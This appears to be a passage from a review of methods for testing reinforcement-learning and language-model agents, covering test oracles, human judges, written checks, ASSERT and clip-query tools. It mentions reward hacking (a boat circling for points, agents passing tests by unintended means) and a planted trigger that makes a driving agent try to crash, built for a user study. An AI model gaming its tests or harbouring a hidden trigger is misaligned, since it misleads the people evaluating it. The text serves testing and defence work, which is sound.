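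Suppose the motorway agent is behind a slow car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road, while two fast cars approach from behind in the left-hand lane. The agent brakes, lets both fast cars go by, overtakes the slow car and reaches the end safely. The tester then removes the first fast car and runs the agent again. This time the space beside the agent is empty, so it pulls out at once and collides with the second fast car. The second situation is easier because it has one car fewer and no new obstacle, so the agent could have avoided the crash by braking and overtaking as it did in the first run.

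The argument depends on the remaining cars behaving identically in both runs. Eniser's team built a highway simulation in which the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lane, and fixed the random numbers that determine when cars join or leave. If drivers reacted to each other, removing one car might let another speed up into the agent's path, and the original manoeuvre might no longer be safe.

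The oracle applies whether the agent crashes or passes. If the agent crashes in a test, the program adds cars at a safe distance to look for a harder version that the agent survives. If the agent passes, the program removes cars to look for an easier version in which it crashes. It tries up to 500 variations for each test. Each must be a small change, because a large one would rarely reveal anything. For example, an agent that copes with heavy traffic is unlikely to crash on an almost empty road.

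The highway task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. With the traffic fixed, the tests contained 79.8 avoidable failures on average. The researchers confirmed 71.2 of these, or 89%, by finding a harder version of the same test that the agent survived. A cruder rule, that the agent should make the same decision in the easier version as in the harder one, identified only 40.3. Counting every crash as a failure would have flagged all the avoidable failures, but also many unavoidable ones.

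When traffic is random, one run of each version is not enough, so Eniser and colleagues ran the agent 50 times in each and compared how often it failed. If it crashed in 10 of 50 runs with less traffic and 4 of 50 with more, they counted the agent as having failed in the easier situation. But a difference over 50 runs can easily arise by chance, especially when the program may try 500 variations and stops at the first one with fewer failures. They considered this method reasonable for their tasks and left proper statistical tests for later work.

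A more basic limitation is that the agent must succeed at least once. If it crashes in both the easier and the harder version, the rule cannot determine whether it has failed, so an agent that crashed in every situation would have no confirmed failures.

The original rule also covers only crashes. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, extended it to reward by requiring that an agent earn, on average, at least as much in an easier situation as in a harder one. They run the agent several times in both and record a failure only if it earns less in the easier situation in every pair of runs. If the two situations were equally rewarding, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time with five pairs (1/2⁵). This version can catch an agent that drives needlessly slowly when there is less traffic. It would probably still pass the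 circling boat, which should score about as well with fewer boats on the water.

*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) concludes that testers should combine metamorphic relations with a check of the final result. For a robot told to pick up an apple, the check is whether it is holding the apple at the end. The metamorphic relations test whether the robot carries out the task consistently when the inputs change, though someone still has to decide how much variation to allow.

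Eniser's original rule requires little expertise, since a tester only has to know what makes a task easier, such as smoother ground or a later deadline. But the researchers supplied this knowledge themselves, as Lin and colleagues did with the hard settings in their study.

### An automatic oracle compared with human judges

*Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, a 2024 paper from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, is one of the few studies to directly compare an automatic oracle with people. Both decided whether a training program contained a bug, rather than whether a finished agent had failed a test.

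The oracle uses fuzzy logic, which has nothing to do with fuzzing. Fuzzy logic replaces yes-or-no answers with degrees between 0 and 1. The oracle first makes up ten target policies at random, each a short list of situations with the action that the agent should take in them. It then has the program train an agent on each target, with rewards for following it, and scores every step as

compliance = closeness to a listed situation × closeness to the listed action

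If the agent's situation matches a listed one to a degree of 0.8 and its action matches to a degree of 0.5, the step scores 0.4. In a sound program, average compliance should rise as training continues. The oracle rejects a training run if compliance tends to fall, or if it levels off and later drops by more than 10% for five periods in a row. It labels the program buggy if fewer than seven of the ten runs pass.

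The human judges were a team of five: one person with a PhD, two graduate students with extensive development experience and two undergraduates with relevant research experience. They watched animations of the agent before and after training and studied graphs of its reward and training error. The researchers planted bugs in 56 versions of a widely used software library and added five correct programs. The tasks were Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and a version of MountainCar.

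| | Frozen Lake | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with bugs | 36 | 20 |
| Programs without bugs | 3 | 2 |
| Bugs found by the human judges | 23 | 8 |
| Bugs found by the fuzzy-logic oracle | 9 | 10 |
| Correct verdicts by the human judges | 25 of 39 (64%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Correct verdicts by the oracle | 12 of 39 (31%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |

The researchers conclude that people do better than the oracle on the simpler task and worse on the more complex one. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests on a difference of two programs out of 22, which could easily be chance. Testing only one task of each kind also provides little evidence about complexity in general.

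The people found 31 of the 56 bugs and the oracle found 19, so neither did well overall. With only five sound programs, a judge who called every program buggy would have been right 92% of the time. Five programs are also too few to establish how often either would raise a false alarm. The table of results lists one false alarm for the people and none for the oracle.

These judges were participants with AI training who could see training graphs, so the results don't transfer directly to non-expert users. A layperson who sees only the finished agent would know less about the training program, but would have a different and often easier question to answer, such as whether the car drove safely.

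### Where human verdicts go wrong

Birchler and colleagues asked 50 people to watch simulated self-driving cars, on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and rate how safe each drive seemed from 1 to 5. They recruited students, researchers and industry contacts, and also advertised outside computer science. The study is not specifically about reinforcement learning, but the judging task is the same.

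People generally agreed with the lane-keeping rule and rated the drives that passed it as safer. But their ratings also reflected things the rule ignores. When the car left its lane, the drive failed the rule whether or not there were obstacles on the road, but people rated it as much less safe if there were. This distinction is useful because leaving the lane is more dangerous when there is something to hit.

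Other influences make the ratings harder to use as test results. Participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, even though they could not steer. This may be partly because they could make the car drive more safely by slowing down, but one participant attributed it to having control. These ratings therefore depend on the participant's role as well as the agent's behaviour. Comments on the same obstacle course also ranged from praise for a smooth drive to complaints about a collision, but the car did not drive identically every time, so they do not measure how often two people would disagree about the same run.

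People can also agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was a failure. The simulated judges in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* all used the same values for each action, yet a strict judge recorded more failures than a lenient one. If one group of users reports 20 failures and another reports 10, the second group may just be more tolerant. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes a similar problem with agents based on language models, where an answer that a product manager accepts may not suit a technical lead. Researchers can reduce the problem by having several people judge the same recordings, but they then need a rule for combining the verdicts.

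People may also tire as they judge failures, though none of these studies measured fatigue. Attention tends to fade when people watch for rare events, and a single fuzzing run can produce thousands of failures to review. In the driving study, participants experienced all the drives in one simulator before moving to the other, so tiredness or familiarity could also have affected the later ratings.

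A judge may also mistake a good decision for a bad one when the agent is the stronger player. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo, trained partly by reinforcement learning, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first suspected was an error. AlphaGo won the game. If a tester had recorded that move as a failure, further training to remove it might have weakened the program.

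The boat and the Go program both did something that looked wrong but scored well, and the spectators were right only about the boat. They knew that the goal of a race is to finish, but to judge the Go move they had to work out its consequences many turns ahead. Users are therefore likely to be more reliable at judging whether an agent is pursuing the right goal than at judging a single decision by an agent that plays better than they do.

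## Checks written by people

Software can rerun a written check on every later episode, whereas a person's verdict applies only to the episode they judged. If a passenger complains that the motorway agent drove too close to a lorry, somebody has to watch the next episode to find out whether it does so again. Writing a check can also take less skill than judging a decision. A tester who cannot tell whether a purchase in a strategy game was wise may still know that a damaged base never recovers.

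### CheckList for language systems

The best-known method for writing such checks comes from language software. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which tests a program through its inputs and outputs alone. The tester works through a list of abilities, such as coping with negation, typing errors or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. For a program that decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, they might look like this:

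- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. "I didn't love the food" is negative.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant. Replacing one city with another in a message to an airline should not change the result.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to the message should not make the result more positive.

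The second and third kinds are metamorphic relations.

Templates turn one idea into many tests. "I didn't love the food" becomes a sentence with gaps for the negation, the verb and the thing, and the software fills the gaps with every combination of words from three lists. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things would give 1,000 sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial program in late 2019, and it failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

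To test whether the method helps people find bugs, they then gave 18 people two hours to test a program that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group had no help, another had the list of abilities, and the third also had templates and a tool that suggested words to fill their gaps. The table gives the averages for each group of six.

| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
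|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug on average, which could easily be chance with groups this small. The participants rated the bugs themselves, although later ratings by another person gave nearly identical results overall. All 18 had taken a graduate course in language processing or had equivalent experience, so the study provides no evidence about laypeople.

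CheckList also helped people who already knew the program well. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment analysis program thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though the product had been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The researchers did much of the programming, so the session mainly shows that the team could come up with useful tests.

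### Rules for an agent's predictions

Lam and colleagues adapted CheckList for agents that plan ahead and called the result C4RL (CheckList for RL). Their agent plays Tug of War, a game built on StarCraft 2. The map has two lanes, top and bottom, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings, which produce troops that march down the lane and attack on their own. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases.

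Before each purchase, the agent builds a search tree. It predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for various combinations of its own purchase and the opponent's, then predicts one further step from each result and estimates its chance of winning. It chooses the purchase that leaves it best off if the opponent makes the strongest reply. The search procedure is standard, so Lam's team assumed that any mistakes came from the learned predictions. A tester therefore only needs to know which predictions are impossible, and doesn't have to follow the agent's whole line of reasoning or play better than the agent.

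For example, to find predictions in which a base regains health, the tester writes

predicted health of the enemy's top base − its health before the step > 5

and the software converts this into a database query and runs it on every predicted step. If the base has 1,400 points of health and the agent predicts 1,425, the difference is 25 and the software flags the prediction. A rise from 1,991 to 1,994 is just as impossible, but this version of the rule ignores it because the tolerance of 5 filters out trivial errors. A chart displays the number of violations at each decision, and the tester can open any decision to see the offending predictions highlighted in the tree.

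The agent's developers applied the rule to one game that the agent had lost. It flagged 26,540 of 103,520 predicted transitions, or about 26%, spread over almost all of the game's 29 decisions. The same rule, applied to the agent's own top base, flagged only 2,403. The errors were most frequent when the agent's base was low on health, so the developers concluded that the agent needed more training in such situations.

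The true rate may be higher than 26%, because the total of 103,520 may count predicted states rather than transitions. Lam and colleagues report at most 1,227 transitions per search tree, so 29 trees could contain no more than 35,583. Each path through a tree contains several predicted states. In either case, the 26,540 violations are failures rather than faults, and a single defect in the prediction model could have caused all of them.

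Another rule concerns cause and effect. Troops called immortals can come only from a building of the right type, so the tester looks for predicted states with immortals in a lane where the agent has no such building. The developers found 663 of these states, 611 of them from the final decision before the agent lost. When they changed one word in the rule so that it covered banelings, a cheaper type of troop, they found two. The agent buys banelings far more often, so the developers suspected that it had too little experience with immortals to learn where they come from.

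Checking a symmetry rule requires new predictions. The two lanes work the same way, so swapping everything in the top lane with everything in the bottom lane should swap the agent's prediction too. If the agent predicts three marines in the second quarter of the top lane, then after the swap it should predict three in the second quarter of the bottom lane. If it predicts five, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, and the tester doesn't have to know which. Lam's software creates the swapped situations automatically and has the agent's model predict the outcome of each.

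### Rules written by students

Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a reinforcement learning course, but none knew the game or the agent. Each two-hour session began with a 30-minute tutorial, and the students kept a sheet of example rules beside them. They wrote 126 rules in total, roughly one every five minutes per student.

The researchers judged 98 of the rules to be sound, meaning that any violation is a genuine error. Another 12 were plausible and usually hold, so a violation is worth investigating. The remaining 16, about one in eight, were wrong because the student had misunderstood the game. A wrong rule may produce thousands of false alarms when software applies it to tens of thousands of predictions. In this study, people who had built the game environment could remove the wrong rules. A team that collected rules from users would need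 someone to do the same.

The 110 sound or plausible rules fell into four categories.

| Category | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 61 | No troops without a building that produces them |
| Symmetry | 22 | Swapping the lanes swaps the prediction |
| Possible range | 20 | Base health stays between 0 and 2,000 |
| One-way change | 7 | Base health never rises |

The largest group of these rules, 26 in all, dealt with impossible wins and losses. One student wrote that an agent whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in the top lane. The agent broke this rule, which surprised the researchers.

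The researchers classed 76 rules as original, 30 as based on errors visible in example screenshots and 5 as adaptations of the handout. These add up to 111 instead of 110, but the original rules are just over two-thirds either way. Some were of kinds the researchers had not thought of. However, the number of rules is a poor measure of how much a tester covered. One student wrote 41 acceptable rules, many near-copies that checked the limits of one quantity after another. Another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the 15 subcategories the researchers identified. Software could generate the near-copies from a template, as CheckList does with sentences.

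These students had AI training, but most of their rules required knowledge of the game rather than of machine learning. Anyone who has played Tug of War knows that troops need a building. The symmetry rules are an exception, because few players would think to check whether the agent treats a mirror image of the game in the same way. People who know the game could therefore plausibly write many of the same rules, especially if the software offered ready-made symmetry checks. They would still have to write the rules in a database-style language. The interface let the students insert item names by clicking on the items, but one student described a rule in English that the language could not express. Nobody has repeated the study with ordinary players.

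The study also did not compare the students with a program. Software could probably find some of the rules by itself, for instance by detecting that base health never rises in any recorded game and then searching for predictions in which it does. It could also compare each prediction with what happened next, but a recorded game contains the results of only the purchases the players made, so a game of 29 decisions provides fewer than 30 comparisons. Written rules can also check the tens of thousands of predictions in the search trees about purchases that nobody made.

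A wrong prediction does not always lead to a wrong move. Suppose the agent estimates its chance of winning at 60% with one purchase and 50% with another. Wrongly predicting an impossible rise in health would not change its choice if the error lowered both estimates by 10 points, but would if it lowered only the first by 15. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents despite these errors. The developers examined one defeat and no victories, so the 26,540 violations do not explain why it lost. A stronger test would be to correct the predictions and check whether the agent then chose differently.

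Rules of this kind also require predictions that a person can read. Lam and colleagues exclude agents such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with learned codes instead of recognisable game positions. An agent that turns observations straight into actions makes no predictions of future states. A tester has to write checks on what these agents do.

### Unit tests for a cooking partner

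In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote behavioural checks for agents that play a version of the video game *Overcooked* with a human partner. The two players earn 20 points for each soup they cook from three onions, pour into a dish and serve. An agent can do well with the partners it trained with but play very badly when a new partner stops to think or leaves a plate in an odd place.

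In ordinary programming, a unit test gives a small part of a program an input and checks the output. Knott and colleagues applied the idea to situations in the kitchen. They first brainstormed situations that might cause trouble, then turned each into a specific arrangement of players and objects in which a person could easily see what the agent should do. They also watched trained agents play and joined in themselves, behaving oddly on purpose to find further weaknesses. Their suite has ten types of test, including these:

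| Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The agent is holding an object that is no use | Put it down |
| The partner is carrying soup and the agent is in the way | Move aside |
| The partner blocks the supply of an object that is also on the counter | Take the one on the counter |
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |

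Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a learned policy may succeed when a plate is on one counter but fail when it is on the next. The score is the share of attempts in which the agent does the right thing within a time limit.

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers also ran an agent that plans with hand-written rules. It passed 86% of the tests of unusual kitchen situations and 95% of those that depend on the partner's behaviour, which is good evidence that these tests are solvable. It scored 75% on tests meant to require memory of what the partner had done, although it has almost no memory, so those tests may measure memory less strictly than the researchers intended.

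The unit tests revealed differences between agents that average reward did not show. In one experiment, some agents began their training episodes at points taken from games between two people, so they practised in a wider range of situations. Their unit test scores generally rose, but their average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which partners they had trained with. A developer who looked only at the reward would have seen no benefit and might have dropped the method.

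The researchers used two kinds of simulated partner, one that imitated recorded human play and one that planned with hand-written rules. Agents trained with both kinds earned more reward than agents trained only with the imitators, but did about equally well on the tests. The researchers think the reward was higher because the 20 partners used to measure it were also a mix of the two kinds. Average reward therefore depends partly on which partners the evaluator chooses.

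However, a higher test score does not prove that an agent would work better with real people. Knott and colleagues had tried to measure that directly, but human partners varied so much that detecting a difference between agents would have required a very large number of games. In user testing generally, a handful of people playing with an agent may find individual failures, but their scores are a poor way to rank similar agents.

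Knott's team left out situations with no single right response. If the partner is holding a plate and a pot needs an onion, the agent should fetch the onion. But if the partner is holding nothing, the agent could reasonably fetch either a plate or an onion, depending on how the partner likes to play. The team suggests that future tests could accept any of several sensible responses. Users might help to list those responses, since they know what they expect from a partner, but the designers wrote all of the existing tests themselves.

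The automatically built suites of Betten and colleagues serve a similar purpose. Developers can use one to screen every new policy for common weaknesses before the more demanding search for failures specific to that policy, and nobody has to imagine the situations first. But a suite that checks only whether a game ends early, as theirs did, could not test whether an agent steps aside for its partner. Hand-written tests can check this kind of behavior, but they cover only what their designers thought of.

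### Checks that an idle agent can pass

An agent can pass a check that only forbids something without doing anything useful. *ProbTest* (2025) describes a tool for testing programs that involve chance, and one example uses Frozen Lake, the grid-crossing task. The first rule is that the agent never falls into a hole within a set number of steps. An agent that shuffled back and forth in a safe corner could pass it. The second rule is that the agent always ends the episode within a set number of steps, either by reaching the goal or by falling into a hole. An agent that walked straight into the nearest hole would pass this rule. If both rules have the same step limit, an agent can pass both only by reaching the goal in time. Because chance affects where the agent moves, one successful run does not show that it always does so.

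Tests can also replace a hand-designed reward during training. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2026) train an agent to pass a set of pass-fail tests on whole episodes, with separate numerical measures to guide its progress. The software compares pairs of episodes, giving priority to the one that passes more tests, and learns a reward from these comparisons. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the method matched or outperformed hand-designed rewards. But passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour once an agent has trained on it, since the agent may have found an unintended way to pass, as the boat did to score points.

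### Tests from plain-language requirements

Writing any of these checks takes some programming. With *Gimitest*, a tester writes code that sets up the situation and records what happens. The tool can also use GPT-4, a language model, to read the environment's source code, pick out settings such as gravity or pole length, and write tests that vary them. This makes situations easier to create, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do in them.

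Microsoft's ASSERT goes further by starting from a requirement in ordinary language. The company released it in June 2026 as free, open-source software for testing language-model agents, which answer questions and operate other software. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for the game-playing and driving agents discussed so far. Nearly all the evidence for ASSERT comes from Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the results because it announced the tool alongside new paid services for companies that build agents (*Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals*, 2026).

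Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* (2026) describes a four-stage process. First, a language model expands the requirement into a detailed list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which developers and policy experts can edit. The software then generates test conversations that cover different types of user, task and tool. It runs the agent on them and records every step, including the agent's use of other software. Finally, a language model judges each run and cites any part of the list that the agent violated.

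Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (2026) works through an example with a demonstration agent for bank support. The agent had to verify authorisation before reading or changing any sensitive customer's data. It had a sound check for deposit accounts, but developers later added loans, investment accounts and client records without connecting them to that check. ASSERT generated requests across all these services, and the agent broke the rule in 8% of 72 test prompts. As with C4RL, a person stated a general rule and software applied it where the person might not have looked.

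A second requirement in the same example concerned people who pressure the agent into acting without proper authority. Stricter instructions stopped all the observed violations, but the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate cases. Using a separate program to screen requests instead also stopped all the observed violations, and the agent mishandled 27% of the legitimate cases, the same as before any change. A team that had written only the prohibition would have rated the two solutions as equal. Microsoft generated all the test cases artificially, so these percentages don't indicate how often a real bank's agent would fail.

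Microsoft also compared ASSERT with a simpler generator of its own that started from the same requirements. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and produced about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. The language-model judges agreed with people in 80% to 90% of cases, and people agreed with each other in about 90%. This suggests the judges are usable for a first pass, but they are less dependable than a rule about base health, which gives the same answer every time.

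The first stage, in which the model expands the requirement, has had a more independent-minded assessment. ASSERT follows a method that Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), most of whom also work at Microsoft, describe in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*. In that method, language models review the literature on a concept, simulate a discussion among experts and draft a detailed definition. Two human experts, one for hate-based rhetoric and one for digital empathy, each spent about 15 hours assessing definitions of their concept. Both gave this method 4 out of 5 for completeness but only 1 out of 5 for clarity. Definitions that the researchers had adapted from published work scored 1 and 2 for clarity, so the problem is not confined to AI-written ones. The scores are only a rough guide, because each concept had one expert and both experts were co-authors. Still,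 ASSERT depends on people correcting its lists, and they can't reliably correct a definition they don't understand.

### Whether a layperson could write the requirement

Microsoft writes in its bank example that writing the requirement "is often the easy part", and in its launch post for ASSERT that vague requirements still produce vague tests. Both can be true, because a requirement that is easy to write may leave most of the decisions to someone else.

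A passenger with no knowledge of AI could write "Don't drive too close to the car in front." To turn this into a check, somebody has to choose a measure, such as a two-second gap. The software would divide the distance to the car ahead by the agent's speed, so 30 metres at 20 metres per second gives 1.5 seconds and the agent fails. But if another driver cuts in 30 metres ahead, the agent breaks the rule through no fault of its own, so the check needs an exception, perhaps allowing three seconds to restore the gap. The agent may also need to accept a smaller gap in a traffic jam.

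Agarwal and colleagues explain why people find it difficult to write checks. People may understand a concept only intuitively, and a definition can easily be too loose to decide any case or so strict that it rules out acceptable ones. Laypeople's free-text requests to search recordings of an agent can be ambiguous for the same reason. A layperson may find it easier to watch a car cut in and judge whether the agent responded acceptably than to foresee that exception and write it down.

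The current tools are also designed for more technical users. ASSERT takes its settings from a configuration file and runs from a command line, and Microsoft describes it as a tool for developers. Even the bank's plain-language requirement referred to `risk_tier`, a field name in the bank's data that no customer would know. A layperson could probably supply the original complaint or wish, and a user who knows the domain could supply many of the exceptions. But the people who wrote the checks in these studies were developers, researchers or students with AI training, so how well other users would do is untested.

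## Searching recorded behaviour with questions

A passenger who can't put every exception to a rule into words may still know which situations they want to see. They could ask for recordings of the agent crossing the motorway behind another car and judge for themselves whether it drove acceptably. Such a question only has to specify which moments to watch, whereas the rules that Lam's students ran over search trees had to state what the agent should do.

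In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) describe a system that answers such questions with video clips. The user chooses from menus, the software turns the choices into a logical formula, and a search program finds the recordings that match it. The system needs only a simulator and the finished agent, not access to the agent's internals.

### From menus to clips

Before anyone asks a question, the developers run the agent and save its episodes. An expert on the task writes yes-or-no descriptions, called predicates, which the software applies to every frame. In highway-env, for example, "lane-1" is true if the agent is in the top lane on the screen, and "behind" is true if a car is ahead of it in the same lane.

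Suppose the user wants to see the agent start in lane 1 behind another car, get clear of the cars ahead at some point, and finish in lane 4. They choose "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and a constraint that "behind" must change along the way. The software writes this as

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The formula is written in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which describes how a sequence of events unfolds. In this notation, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The first part applies to the opening frame. The second requires at least one frame in which the agent is not behind a car, and the third requires the clip to end with the agent in lane 4.

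A very short recording might look like this:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Behind a car | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The program reads forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end. In this example, that is frame 6, where the agent first enters lane 4. It then reads backwards to find where the clip should start. Frames 5 and 4 are unsuitable because the agent is not in lane 1, but frame 3 fits, so the user sees frames 3 to 6. The search then continues from frame 7. The program reads each recording at most twice. In a trial with ten queries, the search took about 0.2 seconds on average, which was less than the time needed to produce the video.

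The user can then refine the question. If they change the constraint so that "behind" stays constant, the formula becomes

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X (behind U lane-4)

where X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". The agent must now stay behind some car all the way to lane 4. By comparing the two sets of clips, the user can see whether traffic ahead affects the way the agent changes lanes.

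The menus for this task allow 30,000 queries, but all of them use the predicates the expert chose. When Amitai and colleagues asked laypeople what was missing, most wanted to specify the agent's speed and its distance from other cars. A passenger who thinks the agent drives too close could therefore ask for clips in which it is behind another car, but would have to watch them and judge by eye whether the gap is too small.

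### From free text to menus

Before adopting menus, the researchers ran pilot studies in which they asked participants to describe in their own words what they would like to see an agent do, including behaviour they would consider a problem. The requests were often too ambiguous for the software to run. Two examples concern an agent that plays *Frogger*, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. One person wanted clips in which "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", without specifying how long the frog should wait. Another asked for the frog to get across the obstacle "the fastest", without saying which obstacle or what to compare it with.

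The researchers then taught participants a simple template with a start, an end and any forbidden actions. For instance, a request for the frog to cross the river without turning back became a start before the river, an end beyond it and a ban on moving down. Participants wrote clearer queries with the template. Menus later replaced it, which also ruled out typing errors. A language model might be able to translate free text into formulas, but the researchers warn that this might work less well because nothing would limit what users ask for. The model would also have to guess how long "takes time" means, and a user might not notice if the guess was wrong.

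Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online to test whether laypeople could understand the menus, and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training, the participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They had to match a clip to the query that could have produced it, a written description to a query, or a query to a description. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and they did better on all six than the 25% expected from guessing.

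Two mistakes caused about 90% of the errors. Some participants mixed up "behind" and "in front of", and others misunderstood or ignored the constraint. In one question, all four queries had a plausible start and end, so only the constraint could distinguish them. Either mistake could mislead a tester. For example, one who confuses "behind" with "in front of" will receive clips of the wrong situation and may draw conclusions from them about the situation they had in mind.

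This is good evidence that most laypeople can quickly learn to read such queries. It is weaker evidence that they can write them, because participants chose from ready-made answers. None of the study's tasks involved finding a failure.

### Clips chosen by the agent's own values

In a second study, the researchers compared ASQ-IT with a method that chooses the clips for the user. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the agent's Q-values (its estimates of future reward) to define the importance of a situation as

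importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

If staying in lane is worth 30, braking 29 and accelerating 12, the importance is 18. If the three actions are worth 30, 29 and 28, the importance is only 2, because the expected outcome is about the same whichever action the agent takes. The software shows the user short clips around the most important situations. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the clips don't all show the same thing.

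Amir and Amir tested the method with agents that had trained for different lengths of time on a *Pac-Man* game. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched summaries of two agents and chose which one should play for them. The odds that they chose the better agent were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips from the agent's games, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best one took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped when the two agents were close in ability. In both experiments, people's confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had chosen correctly.

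This definition of importance has a serious weakness when the task is to find faults rather than to choose the better agent. Suppose the agent has never learned that accelerating towards a slow lorry is dangerous, and values that action at 28 instead of 12. The importance falls from 18 to 2, so the clip will probably not appear in the summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise situations that people would consider important. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds criteria for choosing clips, partly to help people understand an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities.

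### Looking for a planted trigger

For the comparison, Amitai and colleagues built a faulty motorway agent by combining two policies. The first drives normally. Once the agent is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, the second policy takes over and tries to hit other cars. Participants had to work out what triggered the switch.

The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, so the study provides no direct evidence about laypeople. The researchers explain that this kind of task needs motivated participants, whereas people on online platforms reasonably want to finish quickly. A company that asked its customers to explore an agent might have the same difficulty.

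Eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. Both groups first practised on a different faulty agent, choosing its trigger from four options. For the main task, the researchers showed them two clips of the faulty agent, told them it was trying to crash, and asked them to suggest triggers. The students then used their system to test these ideas and gave a final answer.

One student using ASQ-IT first thought that the agent lost control when it was above another car, either in lane 2 specifically or in any lane. The student asked for clips of the first situation and saw the agent start to lose control. A query for the second, with no lane specified, returned mostly clips from lane 2, so the student narrowed it to other lanes. The student then considered whether being in lane 2 was enough by itself, quickly ruled that out, and gave the correct final answer.

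The researchers gave 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for several suggestions that included it, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one. Students could give only one final answer, so a final score of 2 was impossible.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 5 |
| Exact trigger among the first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Mean starting score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
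| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |

Amitai and colleagues describe this as a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but the difference in final answers could easily be chance. Five of the 13 students named the exact trigger. If the choice of system made no difference, the probability that at least four of those five would be in the ASQ-IT group is

(C(8,4) × C(5,1) + C(8,5) × C(5,0)) / C(13,5) = (350 + 56) / 1,287 ≈ 0.32

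where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. A result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur about one time in three even if the two systems were equally good.

The ASQ-IT group's score rose by 0.88 points and the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell by 0.6, but the groups' different starting scores may explain part of this gap. The HIGHLIGHTS group had more room to fall, because four of its five students had already suggested the right trigger. Three of them started on 2 points, a score that no final answer could receive, so their scores had to change, and one rose while two fell. With groups this small, the difference in starting scores may also be luck, in which case the groups would tend to move closer together on a second attempt.

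The session recordings provide better evidence of how the systems differ. Three HIGHLIGHTS users dropped the correct trigger in favour of a more general answer that was only partly right. They could not request the clips that would have tested their ideas, and one said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence." Of the five ASQ-IT users who thought of the right trigger at some point, four confirmed it and gave it as their answer. Being able to ask for a particular situation probably helps people test an explanation, although the lead researcher sat with every participant and may have influenced how they worked.

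The planted fault also suited the menus because its trigger was one lane and one position, and users could select both. Three ASQ-IT users suggested triggers that the menus could not directly express or that had not appeared in the practice task, such as the car's speed. If the real trigger had been a speed above 28 metres per second, ASQ-IT users would have had to notice it by watching.

A program might have found this trigger too. The menus offer 25 combinations of starting lane and position, so software could count how often a crash follows each one and report the worst. This would still require the expert's predicates and a failure that a program can count. In the practice task, the second policy favoured the top lane rather than trying to crash, and a collision counter would miss that preference. The study compared two ways of showing clips to people and did not include an automated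 method.

### Failures that nobody recorded

During the practice task, the student who later tested lane 2 added a difficult finishing position to a query to see whether the agent would fail to reach it. The researcher had to explain that the system shows only clips that satisfy the query. If the agent tries to reach lane 1 and crashes on the way, a query for clips that end in lane 1 will not return that clip. The user would have to query only the starting situation and look for crashes among the results.

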